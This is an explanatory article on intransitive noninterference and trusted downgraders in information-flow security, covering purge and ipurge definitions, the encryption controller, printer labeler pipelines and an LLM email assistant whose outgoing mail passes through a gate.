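# Intransitive Noninterference and Trusted Downgraders

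## Noninterference and the problem of permitted release

Intransitive noninterference is a family of definitions in computer security for systems that must release some secret information, but only through one trusted component, such as an encryption device, a filter or a human reviewer. The definitions express this restriction mathematically, so that engineers can prove that a design releases secret information no other way, or find where it does.

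For example, an email assistant built on a language model might read its owner's private mailbox and draft replies. The drafts must pass through a gate before reaching outsiders, either a sanitizing program or a person who reviews each outgoing message. The owner wants to know that nothing from the mailbox gets out by another route, including routes nobody thought of as communication, such as the serial number a mail server gives the next message.

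The definitions grew out of an older and stricter idea, noninterference, which rules out release altogether. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced it at SRI International in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see. Earlier work, especially by Bell and La Padula in the 1970s, had instead set rules about who may read and write which objects. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, objected that such rules describe a mechanism, so they give no basis for deciding what to do where the mechanism is inadequate. He also objected that a system can obey them and still be obviously insecure, for instance if someone swaps the meanings of "observe" and "alter". Noninterference avoids both problems because it concerns only what users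 can see, whatever mechanism produces it.

Researchers still use noninterference. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that it holds for every AI agent written in the paper's small programming language.

### The machine model

The definitions need a simple picture of a computer system. The version here is the one that Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues (2018), in *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference*, use. A machine has:

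- a set of states, one of which is the initial state s₀;
- a set of actions, where step(s, a) is the state that follows when action a happens in state s;
- a set of security domains, where dom(a) is the domain that performs action a;
- observations, where obs(s, u) is what domain u observes when the machine is in state s.

A security domain is anything that performs actions and makes observations, such as a user, a component or a security level. A history is a finite sequence of actions, usually written α, and s₀ · α is the state the machine reaches by running α from the initial state s₀. The machine is deterministic, so the same history always ends in the same state. It is also asynchronous. A history records the order of actions but not their clock times, so the model does not capture timing leaks unless the designer adds time to it.

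A policy is a set of permitted direct flows between domains. The notation u → v means that u may influence v. Every domain may influence itself, since nothing could prevent that.

The adversary is passive: she only observes what is visible from one domain and tries to deduce information she is not allowed to have. Eggert and colleagues consider systems whose trusted and untrusted parts share hardware to save money, such as a single desktop machine on which an intelligence analyst handles both secret and public material. This sharing creates covert channels, which are paths that carry information although no designer intended them to.

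### Noninterference as a purge

Goguen and Meseguer's test for interference is to delete the suspect actions and see whether anyone notices. For an observer u and a history α, let purge(α, u) be what remains of α after deleting every action whose domain may not influence u directly. The machine is secure if, for every history α and every domain u,

obs(s₀ · α, u) = obs(s₀ · purge(α, u), u).

Later authors call this condition P-security. Van der Meyden (2012), in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*, explains that each domain observes what it would have observed if only the actions that may influence it had taken place. Equivalently, if two histories α and α′ have the same purge for u, then u must observe the same thing after both. The two forms agree because purging a second time deletes nothing further.

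Suppose a policy for two domains, High and Low, contains Low → High but not High → Low. Both domains share a printer. Low prints a page, High prints a page, and Low prints another, which gives the history "l h l". The purge for High leaves this history unchanged, because Low may influence High. The purge for Low deletes High's action and leaves "l l".

Now suppose that the printer numbers all jobs from a single counter and that Low can see the number of its latest job. Low sees 3 after "l h l" and 2 after "l l", so the machine fails the test. Low has learned that someone in High printed something, even though it saw none of the page's contents. If each domain has its own counter, Low sees 2 in both cases, which removes this leak. The machine may still be insecure, because the equation must hold for all histories and all observers.

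Research on programming languages mostly uses a version of noninterference that varies secret data instead of deleting secret actions. In *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy*, Ching and Zhang (2026) require that two runs of a program produce the same public outputs if only their secret inputs differ. Sabelfeld and Sands (2009) point out in *Declassification* that the two versions protect slightly different things. The two-run version protects the secret part of memory, whereas the purge hides even the fact that a secret event occurred. In the printer example, Low would have learned too much even if High's page were blank.

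Both versions are convincing because of what they imply about an observer's knowledge, although neither mentions it. Broberg, van Delft and Sands (2015), in *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies*, argue that anyone defending the two-run test to a non-expert would end up explaining that an observer of the public outputs could not deduce anything about the secrets. They prefer to state the security condition in those terms from the start and keep the two-run comparison as a tool for proofs.

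### Multilevel security

Noninterference suited the military classification systems of its time well. Under multilevel security, every domain has a label such as Unclassified, Secret or Top Secret, and information may flow from a lower label to a higher one but never down. Formally, u → v holds exactly when the label of u is at or below the label of v. The order may be partial, so two Top Secret projects can be in separate compartments with no flow between them. Goguen and Meseguer needed only one noninterference condition per level to express a simple ordering of this kind. The condition requires that nothing done by users at that level or above affects what users below it see.

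Such a policy is always transitive. If Unclassified may influence Secret and Secret may influence Top Secret, then Unclassified may influence Top Secret. Rushby proved that the converse holds as well, so that every transitive policy is a multilevel policy, even if its author never thought of levels. (Dorothy Denning had found essentially the same result in 1976.)

For any transitive policy, the proof puts two domains in the same class if each may influence the other. The classes serve as labels. One class is at or below another if some member of the first may influence some member of the second. Two different classes can't be below each other, because their members could then influence one another and would already be in the same class. The classes therefore form a partial order, which permits exactly the flows of the original policy.

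This result means that no choice of labels can express a policy that lets information flow from A to C only through B, because such a policy is not transitive.

### Why release breaks the definition

Real systems often need to release some secret information, which strict noninterference forbids. Eggert and colleagues mention the distribution of battle plans, answers to freedom-of-information requests and encrypted messages that cross an insecure network. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a statistics office that publishes the average of a set of secret salaries, and a seller who hands over secret information once the buyer has paid. Even a login screen that rejects a wrong password releases a little information, because the person typing now knows one string that is not the password.

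The usual remedy is a downgrader, a trusted domain through which information may pass from a secret domain to a less secret one. The policy becomes High → Downgrader → Low, with no direct flow from High to Low. In the email example, High is the assistant with mailbox access, the downgrader is the gate, and Low is everyone outside.

Eggert and colleagues use a very small machine to show what the purge makes of this policy. The machine holds one bit of information, namely whether High has ever performed its action h. High and the downgrader see the bit change from 0 to 1 at once. Low sees the change only when the downgrader next performs its own action d. This is how a gate ought to behave, and by any ordinary standard the machine is secure. Its short histories look like this to Low:

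| History | Purge for Low | What Low observes |
|---|---|---|
| h | (empty) | 0 |
| d | d | 0 |
| d h | d | 0 |
| h d | d | 1 |

The machine fails P-security because of the last line. High has no direct flow to Low, so the purge deletes h, and "h d" becomes "d". P-security then requires Low to observe the same thing after "h d" as after "d" alone, but Low observes 1 in one case and 0 in the other. A gate that satisfied P-security could still send messages, but it would be useless as a downgrader because nothing in them could depend on what the assistant had drafted.

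Adding High → Low to the policy does not repair this, because the purge for Low then deletes nothing. Both sides of the equation are identical, so every machine passes for Low, even one that copies the whole mailbox to outsiders without going through the gate. The three flows High → Downgrader, Downgrader → Low and High → Low form a transitive policy, which by Rushby's result is a multilevel one, and Low has the highest clearance in its ordering. If outsiders may also write to the assistant, as they do with email, the flows form a cycle, and any transitive policy that contains them gives all three domains the same label.

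Rushby found only one sensible reading of an intransitive policy under the original purge. If A may influence B and B may influence C, but A must have no effect on C, then B must consist of two isolated halves, one that A can influence and one that can influence C. It would be more natural to treat the halves as separate domains, which makes the policy transitive again. He concluded that intransitive policies have no useful interpretation under this definition. Most later authors agree, although van der Meyden notes that some still favor applying the purge to such policies, and cites Roscoe and Goldsmith.

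A practical workaround was to declare the downgrader a "trusted process" and exempt it from the policy. Goguen and Meseguer thought this "unnecessarily dangerous", since an exempt component may do anything. They wanted a precise policy for how the component interacts with the rest of the system, and then a proof that the system satisfies it. Their 1982 paper lists downgrading and intransitive flow among the things it can handle. According to Rushby, the method they proposed for this was incorrect, and they recognised the error in their second paper. The purge does not depend on what happens after h. Haigh and Young's intransitive purge is based on the idea that an action by High should count for Low if the downgrader acts later, and should be deleted otherwise.

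Noninterference is still criticised as too strict, despite all these repairs. Ching and Zhang call it the de facto policy for information flow, but say it is widely recognised to be too strict for real applications. They attribute this to its assumption that the secrecy of a piece of data never changes, whereas a sealed bid, for example, becomes public when the auction closes.

### Four questions about release

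By the 2000s there were many competing definitions of acceptable release, and it was often unclear how they related to each other. Sabelfeld and Sands sorted them by four questions about declassification, their term for deliberate release:

- What information may come out, for example at most four digits of a credit card number?
- Who controls the release, given that an attacker who gains control of it can launder other secrets through it?
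- Where in the system may release happen, so that no other part can let anything out?
- When may it happen, for example only after the seller has confirmed payment for a software key?

A policy can settle one question about release without settling the others. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may log at most four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase. This rule limits what may be released but doesn't restrict who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them asks for different ones with each purchase and soon has the whole number.

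*Agent libOS* (2026) cites these questions in describing a runtime system for agents built on language models. The system permits each release only once, and only for a particular actor, recipient and payload, but it does not establish noninterference.

Intransitive noninterference addresses the third question. A proof that every message from the assistant passed through the gate would not show whether the reviewer was paying attention or whether the sanitizer removes the right things. Rushby makes the same point about his main example, a device that encrypts the body of a message and lets the header bypass encryption. He says that what the two trusted components, the encryption and the bypass, must do is a separate problem.

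"Where" covers two kinds of locality. Level locality concerns the path that information takes between security levels or domains, and the standard example is High → Downgrader → Low. Code locality concerns the places in a program's text where information may be released, usually statements that the programmer has marked. Sabelfeld and Sands treated code locality as, loosely, a simple instance of intransitive noninterference, with the marked statements acting as the downgrader. Six years later, Broberg, Sands and a third colleague called the two kinds "only remotely related at best". Level locality can be part of the policy itself, as arrows between domains, but code locality concerns which arrows are in force at a given moment of the program's run, and a fixed set of arrows cannot express that.

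The email assistant's program might contain a single marked line that releases text, but if that line runs whenever the language model triggers it, there is no gate. Conversely, a gate that runs as a separate component might release text from fifty places in its own code, and every message from High to Low would still go through the downgrader.

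## Drawing the policy of domains, permitted flows and downgraders

To apply intransitive noninterference, a designer names the security domains and then draws an arrow for every direct flow the policy permits. The designer usually omits arrows from a domain to itself, since every policy includes them. The drawing is the whole policy, so it also forbids any flow the designer forgot to draw.

Chong and van der Meyden (2014), in *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security*, point out that domains may share hardware, code and data, and that a key difficulty is making the system respect the arrows despite this sharing. Their work follows MILS (Multiple Independent Levels of Security and Safety), a US Air Force initiative that divides design into two stages. Engineers first draw the components and the permitted communication between them. They then choose mechanisms, such as physical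 isolation or cryptography, that keep the components apart even where they share processors, files and network links.

### The encryption controller

The standard drawing shows a device that sits between a host computer and a network and encrypts what the host sends. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) calls the side facing the host Red and the side facing the network Black, following cryptographers' usage. Messages arrive at Red in plaintext. Their bodies pass through an encryption unit, Crypto. Their headers travel unencrypted through a second channel, Bypass, because network switches must read them to route the messages. Black rejoins the headers and the encrypted bodies and sends them out.

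The policy has four arrows:

- Red → Crypto
- Crypto → Black
- Red → Bypass
- Bypass → Black

There is no arrow from Red to Black. Everything Black sends comes from Red, so the two sides have to communicate, but they may do so only through Crypto and Bypass. In Rushby's design each component had its own box, and the only cables between the boxes were the ones in the drawing. On a single processor, software has to provide the same separation.

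The drawing also helps show which parts of the device have to be correct. Rushby considered Red's software too large and complex to verify, so nobody could rule out that it would send user data through Bypass unencrypted. To address this, he put a "censor" into Bypass, a fairly simple program that checks whether passing traffic looks like legitimate protocol messages. Eggert and colleagues likewise trust only Crypto and Bypass, which they assume are simple enough to verify. Red may contain hostile code, and Black works at a low security level. The drawing cannot show how much hostile code in Red could still hide in a header, because that depends on the censor.

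### Classification levels with a downgrader

In his 1992 report, Rushby also drew the usual four levels, Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, with a single Downgrader beside them. Information may move up freely but down only through the Downgrader. Eggert and colleagues draw three levels with two downgraders. DownS releases information from Top-Secret to Secret, and DownP releases it from Secret to Public.

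Adding a second downgrader in series tightens a policy. With only one, top-secret information can reach the lowest level in a single release, and one faulty component can expose everything. With two, the information must pass DownS, enter Secret, and then pass DownP. Adding a second downgrader in parallel loosens a policy because it creates another route that can leak. Crypto and Bypass are arranged this way, so each is a complete route from Red to Black, and a leak in either is enough to expose Red's information.

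### The printer labeler and assured pipelines

The third classical drawing comes from a US Department of Defense rule that every printed document must carry the correct security label. A small program that only adds labels is much easier to check than a printer driver that adds them, and it lets the driver stay as it is. The driver is a large program, as the *Handbook of Information Security Management* explains, so it is hard to prove that it labels documents accurately, and any change to it may introduce new flaws.

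This works only if no document can reach the printer without going through the labeler. In *Absorbing Covers and Intransitive Non-Interference*, Pinsky writes the policy as User → Labeler → Printer, with no arrow from User to Printer. Boebert and Kain, who worked on a secure computer for Honeywell in the 1980s, used the term "assured pipeline" for arrangements like this, in which data going from a particular source to a particular destination must pass through a particular subsystem.

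They built the pipeline with type enforcement. Under this mechanism every program runs in a domain, every data object has a type, and a fixed table lists what each domain may do with each type. For the labeler, the table looks like this:

| Domain | Unlabeled data | Labeled data |
|---|---|---|
| User | read and write | no access |
| Labeler | read | read and write |
| Printer | no access | read |

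The policy's arrows follow from the table, because information can flow from one domain to another if the first may write a type that the second may read. User can write unlabeled data, which Labeler can read, and Labeler can write labeled data, which Printer can read. User can write nothing that Printer can read, so there is no arrow from User to Printer. The table also permits no backward flow, since Printer cannot write and User cannot read what Labeler writes. A second table controls which programs each program may start, and lets user programs call the labeler but not the output program.

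An early version of the Honeywell machine used integrity levels, which rank data by trustworthiness and stop programs from writing to data of a higher rank. Boebert and Kain found that no ranking can enforce a pipeline in which data passes through a labeler before printing. If labeled and unlabeled data have the same rank, a hostile program can remove the labels before printing. If labeled data ranks higher, the labeler has to write upward and needs an exemption from the rules. If labeled data ranks lower, hostile programs can tamper with the labels, as they can when the ranks are equal.

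Secrecy levels fail in a similar way. The blog post *Security Anti-Pattern* (2008) considers three processes, where the first receives data, the second scans it for viruses and the third sends it on. Labeling them Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret permits the intended flow, but it also lets the first process write directly to the third, bypassing the virus scanner.

Type enforcement later reached commercial products. According to the *Handbook of Information Security Management*, Secure Computing built it into the Sidewinder firewall, which confines even an intruder with full administrator rights to one domain. SPARTA, a catalogue of security measures for spacecraft, lists a linear pipeline of content filters among its controls for transfers between security domains.

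### The email assistant

The email assistant has four domains: Mailbox, Model (the language model), Gate and Outside (everyone else). The permitted flows form a ring:

Outside → Mailbox → Model → Gate → Outside

Incoming mail needs no check, but outgoing mail must pass Gate. There is no arrow from Mailbox or Model to Outside.

In 1981 Rushby discussed a system with a very similar policy, the ACCAT Guard, which exchanged messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one. Messages passed freely upward, but a human "Security Watch Officer" had to review each downward message and decide whether to release it. The Guard ran on an operating-system kernel that permitted only upward flow, so downward messages depended on trusted processes that could bypass this rule. Verifying those processes took far more resources than planned. Rushby thought it plainly inappropriate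 to build such a system on a kernel that enforced the rules for only one direction.

Besides direct email, the missing arrows forbid an automatic reply that the mailbox is full, which would be a flow from Mailbox to Outside. They also forbid Model from loading an image from the sender's server when it opens a message, because the sender would learn that the message has a reader, which is a flow from Model to Outside. Model can't delete or file mail either, since that would change Mailbox, and Gate can't tell Model why it rejected a draft. A designer who wants these last two features can add arrows from Model to Mailbox and from Gate to Model. Outside would still receive information only from Gate.

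The drawing does not mark Gate as trusted. Gate and Mailbox have the same formal role, since Model can reach Outside only through Gate and Outside can reach Model only through Mailbox, but Mailbox is not expected to filter anything. The designer therefore has to state separately which domains are trusted and what they are trusted to do.

### How finely to divide the system

If the designer had drawn Model and Gate as a single domain, Assistant, the policy would contain Assistant → Outside, and the language model could write to anyone without a check. A component that checks another therefore needs its own domain. Likewise, if the owner wants every message to pass both a sanitizer and a reviewer, a single Gate is not enough, because the policy would allow messages to skip one of them. The designer would have to draw Model → Sanitizer → Reviewer → Outside.

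Chong and van der Meyden use a precise rule for dividing domains, which comes from van der Meyden's earlier work. A detailed policy refines a coarser one if there is a function r that assigns every detailed domain to a coarse domain, such that

- every coarse domain has at least one detailed domain in it, and
- whenever u → v holds in the detailed policy, r(u) → r(v) holds in the coarse one.

In the email example, r can assign Mailbox and Model to High and leave Gate and Outside as they are. The arrow from Mailbox to Model then stays within High, which every policy permits. The other three arrows become High → Gate, Gate → Outside and Outside → High, which is the simple downgrader policy plus incoming mail.

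Van der Meyden proved that refinement preserves TA-security, the guarantee that an observer learns no more than permitted actions could have passed on. If a system is TA-secure for the detailed policy, it is also TA-secure for the coarse one. Engineers can therefore prove a property from a simple drawing and rely on it in a more detailed design. Chong and van der Meyden give the example of a database system whose six domains are high and low versions of users, database programs and files. The high database program may read the low files, but the low program may not read the high ones. Every permitted flow fits the two-domain policy in which Low may influence High, so any property that follows from that policy also holds for the database.

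The converse of the theorem does not hold. An assistant that satisfies the coarse policy might still let Model delete mail, because Mailbox and Model are both in High.

### What a missing arrow forbids

Dorothy Denning argued in 1976 that leaving out an arrow can make a policy inconsistent. If a value may move from A to B, and values in B may move to C, then the value may also move to C, so forbidding A → C makes no sense. Ahmadpanah, Askarov and Sabelfeld point out in *Nontransitive Policies Transpiled* (2021) that this argument assumes a value loses its original classification when it moves.

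The missing arrow from A to C can mean two things. An intransitive policy forbids only the direct flow, so A's information may reach C if B passes it on. A nontransitive policy, which Lu and Zhang proposed in 2020, prevents A's information from reaching C by any route. The second kind suits a user of a social network who wants her friends, but not their friends, to see her personal data.

Lu and Zhang's main example is a program with three components, Alice, Bob and Charlie. The policy permits the flows Alice → Bob and Bob → Charlie. Alice sends a value to Bob, which stores it as data1. Bob also has its own value, data2. Bob's method good() sends data2 to Charlie, and its method bad() sends data1.

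One can test the nontransitive policy by running the program twice and changing only Alice's value, say from 1 to 2. Only Bob and Charlie may influence Charlie, so Charlie must end up with the same value in both runs. The program passes with good() because Charlie receives data2 both times, but fails with bad() because Charlie receives 1 in the first run and 2 in the second. Under the intransitive policy both methods are acceptable, because Alice's value reaches Charlie only through Bob.

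The email assistant gives the same pattern of answers:

| Behavior | Intransitive policy | Nontransitive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob sends Charlie its own value | permitted | permitted |
| Bob sends Charlie Alice's value | permitted | forbidden |
| Alice sends Charlie a value directly | forbidden | forbidden |
| Gate sends Outside a fixed notice every morning | permitted | permitted |
| Gate sends Outside a draft from Model | permitted | forbidden |
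| Model sends Outside a draft directly | forbidden | forbidden |

The assistant needs the intransitive policy, since under the nontransitive one it could never send a reply that Model had written.

Nontransitive policies resemble the original purge, under which Rushby would have split the middle domain in two. In a program without bad(), those two domains would be data1 and data2. Lu and Zhang nevertheless keep Bob as a single domain, because labeling components is less work for programmers than labeling every variable.

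Ahmadpanah and colleagues showed that software can do the splitting automatically. Their method gives each variable a source copy, which holds its initial value, and a sink copy, which receives its final value. A source's label is the set containing only its own component, and a sink's label is the set of all components that may influence it. Information may flow from a source to a sink only if the source's label is a subset of the sink's. For example, Alice's source has the label {Alice} and Charlie's sink has the label {Bob, Charlie}, so information may not flow from Alice's source to Charlie's sink.

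Subset relations are transitive, so ordinary tools can check the result. JOANA, an existing analyzer for Java programs, reported an illegal flow from Alice to Charlie in the transformed program and found no violation after the researchers removed the call to bad().

### What the drawing leaves out

A drawing shows which component releases information, but not what it should release. Even a labeler that prints "Unclassified" on every page satisfies the policy User → Labeler → Printer. Eggert and colleagues say that such policies are meant to express only the architecture of information flow. Chong and van der Meyden add functions to the arrows to limit what may pass along them.

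Boebert and Kain divided their security argument for the labeler into three parts. The type enforcement table is enough to show that only labeled documents reach the printer. To show that nothing changes the labels afterwards, they also had to inspect and test the output program, and to show that the labels are correct, they had to analyze the labeler's code. Earlier proofs had mostly covered only that code, so they established that the labeler worked properly whenever a program called it, but left open whether a document could reach the printer without it.

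## Stating the guarantee with the intransitive purge

For the policy High → Downgrader → Low, the ordinary purge deletes all of High's actions, even those the downgrader has had a chance to release. Most later work starts from a definition in which whether an action is deleted depends on the actions that follow it. Researchers took about ten years to formulate this definition precisely.

### From channel control to multidomain security

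Goguen and Meseguer tried to express channel control in 1982 by defining a channel as a set of commands. One group of users communicates with another only through the channel if none of the first group's commands outside the set affect what the second group sees. This definition works when the channel command contains the whole message, but it fails when a user writes a file and then sends it, and only "send" belongs to the channel. Deleting the earlier "write" changes what the recipient sees, so the system fails the test even though the information reached the recipient only through the permitted command.

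The same paper introduced conditional noninterference to handle permissions that change over time. Under this kind of rule, one group must not affect another whenever some condition holds on the history so far. For example, a user's command must have no effect unless someone has already given that user the right to issue it. *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* (Zhang, 2010) calls such rules pre-conditional. Post-conditional rules depend on what happens after an action. For example, a rule might require a secret message to be encrypted before it leaves.

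A downgrader needs a post-conditional rule. Take the history "h1 d h2", in which High acts, the downgrader acts, and High acts again. A pre-conditional rule might forbid High from affecting Low until the downgrader has acted. The purge for Low would then delete h1, because d has not happened yet, and keep h2. It should instead delete h2 and keep h1, since d could have released h1 but not h2.

Goguen and Meseguer returned to the problem in *Unwinding and Inference Control* (1984), a paper mainly about proof methods for multilevel security. According to Mullins's *Nondeterministic Admissible Interference* (2000), their idea was that, at any point, High's actions since the last downgrading action have no effect on Low. But Mullins and Rushby agree that Haigh and Young gave the first satisfactory treatment.

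Haigh and Young worked at Honeywell on the Secure Ada Target, a secure computer design that used type enforcement to build assured pipelines like the one for the printer labeler. They needed one guarantee for its classification levels and another for its pipelines, and they called the second "multidomain security". They presented both in *Extending The Non-Interference Version Of MLS For Sat* (1986) and published a more polished version, *Extending the Noninterference Version of MLS for SAT* (1987), the following year. (MLS stands for multilevel security and SAT for the Secure Ada Target.)

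They described only informally which actions the purge should delete. Rushby defined this formally in 1992. His earlier method was to remove the mechanisms behind the intended channels and prove that the remaining components were isolated, but it turned out to have a subtle flaw. He adopted Haigh and Young's definition of security but disputed their theorem about how to prove it. He also recognized that channel control, type enforcement and multidomain security all have intransitive policies.

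### The two functions

Rushby's definition uses two functions. The first, sources(α, u), is the set of domains whose information at the start of history α could reach the observer u by the end of α through permitted flows alone. In the definition, ε is the empty history, and aα is the history that begins with action a and continues with α.

- sources(ε, u) = {u}
- sources(aα, u) = sources(α, u) ∪ {dom(a)}, if dom(a) → v for some v in sources(α, u)
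- sources(aα, u) = sources(α, u) otherwise

In the first clause, no actions occur, so u has only its own information. The second clause adds the domain that performs a to the set if that domain may directly influence some domain v already in the set. Domain v is in the set because the actions in α give its information a permitted route to u. If there is no such v, the third clause leaves the set unchanged.

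The second function, ipurge(α, u), is the intransitive purge. It uses these sets to decide which actions to keep.

- ipurge(ε, u) = ε
- ipurge(aα, u) = a ipurge(α, u), if dom(a) is in sources(aα, u)
- ipurge(aα, u) = ipurge(α, u) otherwise

The purge leaves an empty history unchanged. For any other history, it keeps the first action if its domain is among the sources and deletes it otherwise, then treats the rest of the history the same way. Eggert and colleagues describe the result as the largest subsequence that could form part of a permitted chain of effects ending at u.

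A machine is IP-secure if, for every history α and every domain u,

obs(s₀ · α, u) = obs(s₀ · ipurge(α, u), u).

This is the equation for P-security with a different purge. As before, an equivalent form compares two histories that purge to the same sequence, because a second purge deletes nothing more. An action that the purge deletes adds no domain to the set of sources, so removing it does not change whether any other action is deleted.

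In Rushby's version, an observer learns about the state by performing an action and receiving an output, whereas Haigh and Young let it inspect the state directly. Rushby checked that this difference hardly matters by changing his formal specification to match theirs and rerunning his computer-checked proofs. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) still uses the same two functions to define intransitive noninterference for concurrent systems.

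### A history worked from right to left

The recursion starts with the first action of a history, but whether to keep that action depends on the set of sources for the remaining actions. Working backward from the last action is therefore easiest by hand. For the history "h1 d h2" and the observer Low, the set initially contains only Low.

1. The last action is h2. High may not influence Low directly, and the set contains nobody else, so the purge deletes h2.
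2. The next action to the left is d. The downgrader may influence Low, so the purge keeps d and the downgrader joins the set.
3. The first action is h1. High may influence the downgrader, which is now in the set, so the purge keeps h1.

The result is "h1 d". The three ways of purging the history for Low leave different actions:

| Purge | What remains of "h1 d h2" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary purge | d |
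| Pre-conditional rule "no effect until the downgrader has acted" | d h2 |
| Intransitive purge | h1 d |

IP-security therefore requires that Low observe the same thing after "h1 d h2" as after "h1 d". Low may learn about h1 but not about h2. The definition does not require the downgrader to release h1, so a machine that never shows Low anything is also IP-secure for Low.

The one-bit machine that failed P-security passes this test. The intransitive purge for Low keeps all the downgrader's actions and everything High did before the last of them, and Low's observation depends on nothing else. The machine also passes for High and the downgrader, because each sees only whether High has ever acted, and the purges for both keep all of High's actions.

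Every P-secure machine is also IP-secure. The intransitive purge deletes only actions that the ordinary purge also deletes, so a history and its intransitive purge have the same ordinary purge. In a P-secure machine, the observer therefore sees the same thing after the history as after its intransitive purge.

Zhang disagrees with Rushby's view that P-security has no useful meaning for an intransitive policy. His example is a machine with two bits, where A's action flips a bit that B sees and B's action flips a bit that C sees. The machine is P-secure for A → B → C, because nothing A does changes the bit C sees. B can look at the first bit and decide whether to flip the second, so information can travel from A to C, but only if B knows it and chooses to pass it on.

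This reading suits a human reviewer who reads a draft on one screen and retypes it on another. The typing is the reviewer's own action, so the ordinary purge keeps it, including the words typed. If the reviewer instead presses an "approve" button, the machine copies text that came from the assistant's earlier actions, which the ordinary purge deletes. A sanitizing program has the same problem because its output depends on the draft it processes, so both kinds of gate need IP-security.

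### The email assistant

The policy for the email assistant is the ring Outside → Mailbox → Model → Gate → Outside. Suppose that Mailbox hands over a contract, Model reads it, and Gate sends a reply. Mailbox then hands over a medical report, and Model reads that too. For the observer Outside, the purge works backwards through these five actions:

| Action, starting with the last | Domains in the set | Permitted flow into the set | Decision |
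|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the medical report | Outside | none | delete |
| Mailbox hands over the medical report | Outside | none | delete |
| Gate sends a reply | Outside | Gate → Outside | keep |
| Model reads the contract | Outside, Gate | Model → Gate | keep |
| Mailbox hands over the contract | Outside, Gate, Model | Mailbox → Model | keep |

What Outside observes may depend on mail that Model read before Gate's last action, but not on mail that Model read afterwards. This protects both the contents of the medical report and the fact that Model read it. If handing over a different report counts as a different action, the purge deletes that action too, so Outside must observe the same thing whichever report was handed over.

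If Mailbox had handed over the medical report just before Gate sent the reply, but Model had not yet read it, the purge would still delete the handover. Mailbox may directly influence Model but not Gate, and Model does nothing afterwards that could pass the information on. The coarser policy, which puts Mailbox and Model in High, would keep the handover because High may influence Gate directly.

Now suppose that Model loads an image from the sender's server whenever it opens a letter. After Mailbox hands over a letter and Model reads it, Outside sees a request for the image. Gate has not acted, so the intransitive purge deletes both actions and leaves the empty history. Outside sees no request after the empty history, so the machine violates the guarantee. This is true even if Gate acts later, because the equation must hold for every history, including the one that stops just before Gate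 acts.

The same rule applies to every other observer. Gate may not send its decision on a draft directly to Model, but Model may receive that information through the recipient's reply. Gate sends the message, Outside replies, and Mailbox delivers the reply to Model. The purge for Model keeps all three actions because each domain may influence the next.

### Why the whole later history matters

To decide whether to keep an action by High, the purge has to look at every later action up to the moment of observation, not just the next one. In "h l l d", Low acts twice before the downgrader, d, but d can still release what High did.

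For the purge to keep an action, the later downgrader actions must also come in the right order. Suppose the chain is Top-Secret → DownS → Secret → DownP → Public, and t, x, s and y are actions by the first four domains, in that order. The purge for Public keeps every action in "t x s y" but only y in "t y x s". In the second sequence, DownP acted before DownS had released anything to Secret, so y could not have passed on information about t.

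Several routes may also be open at once. In the encryption controller, an action by Red may affect Black if either Crypto or Bypass acts afterwards. The set of sources covers all such routes, so the purge does not have to examine each one separately.

Adding actions to the end of a history can bring back an action that the purge had deleted. The purge for Low deletes h2 from "h1 d h2", but it keeps every action in "h1 d h2 d". What Low may know at any moment depends only on the purge of the history so far, so the machine doesn't have to predict later actions. h2 is secret until the second d, after which it may become visible to Low.

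If the purge keeps an action, it still keeps that action when more actions are added to the end of the history, because the added actions can only add domains to the set. This fits the ordinary idea of release, since nobody can take back information that the downgrader has already released to Low.

### Transitive policies and nondeterministic machines

For a transitive policy, the intransitive purge deletes the same actions as the ordinary one. Rushby proved this by first showing that every domain in sources(α, u) may influence u directly. This is true of the empty history, whose only source is u. If it is true of α, and adding an action a to the front of α adds a's domain to the set, then that domain may influence some v already in the set, and v may influence u. Since the policy is transitive, a's domain may influence u directly.

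The intransitive purge therefore keeps only actions that the ordinary purge would keep. It also keeps all of them, because u is always in the set, so any domain that may influence u directly qualifies. With Unclassified → Secret → Top Secret, for example, a chain through Secret makes no difference because the policy already allows Unclassified to influence Top Secret directly.

Rushby called it a historical accident that researchers developed the transitive theory first. He recommended starting from the intransitive definition and treating multilevel security as a special case with a simpler purge. Starting there also removes the need to explain why the ordinary purge gives the wrong result on intransitive policies, because nobody would apply it to them.

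The definition assumes that the same history always leads to the same state. Mullins showed what can go wrong without this assumption. He first adapted the purge by splitting each history after its last downgrading action and deleting High's actions only from the second part. The shortened history must still be one the system can produce.

In his counterexample, a downgrading action can lead to either of two states. In one, Low can take a certain action only after High has acted again, so Low's action reveals that High acted. In the other, Low can take that action anyway. The test misses the leak because the system can still produce the shortened history through the second state. Mullins's stricter condition, admissible interference, applies the test separately to each state the system might be in after the last downgrading action. The email assistant has the same problem if its language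 model samples words at random.

### The exact guarantee

In the email example, IP-security guarantees that nothing Mailbox or Model does can affect what Outside observes until Gate next acts. The definition does not require the effect to pass through Gate.

Suppose Model can write to memory that Gate never reads, and the mail server attaches the contents of that memory to the next message Gate sends. Outside then receives text that Gate has never read. The machine still passes the test for Outside, because the purge keeps everything Model did before Gate's last action, including its writes to the hidden memory. Zhang notes that a channel may forward information that it has not observed under such policies. Van der Meyden argues that such flows contradict the intuition behind Haigh and Young's definition.

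The purge also treats all of Gate's actions alike. Rejecting a draft counts as an action just as sending one does, and after either, Outside may observe anything Model did earlier. In Zhang's more general framework, a designer can divide a domain's actions into groups and let only some groups serve as a channel, for example by specifying that sending a message releases information and rejecting one does not. Even then, a single approved message would permit Outside to learn about everything Model had read by then, whether or not the message mentioned it.

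## Choosing a stronger guarantee about order and unseen information

IP-security limits which actions an observer may learn about, but not what the observer may learn about their order. It also permits releases containing information the downgrader never saw. Van der Meyden criticized the definition in a 2007 conference paper, *What, Indeed, Is Intransitive Noninterference?*, and in a longer 2015 journal article. He proposed three stricter definitions: TA-security, which restricts what an observer may learn about order, and TO-security and ITO-security, which also restrict the release of unseen information.

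### Two secret domains with separate downgraders

Van der Meyden's example has two secret domains, H1 and H2, each with its own downgrader to Low:

- H1 → D1 → Low
- H2 → D2 → Low

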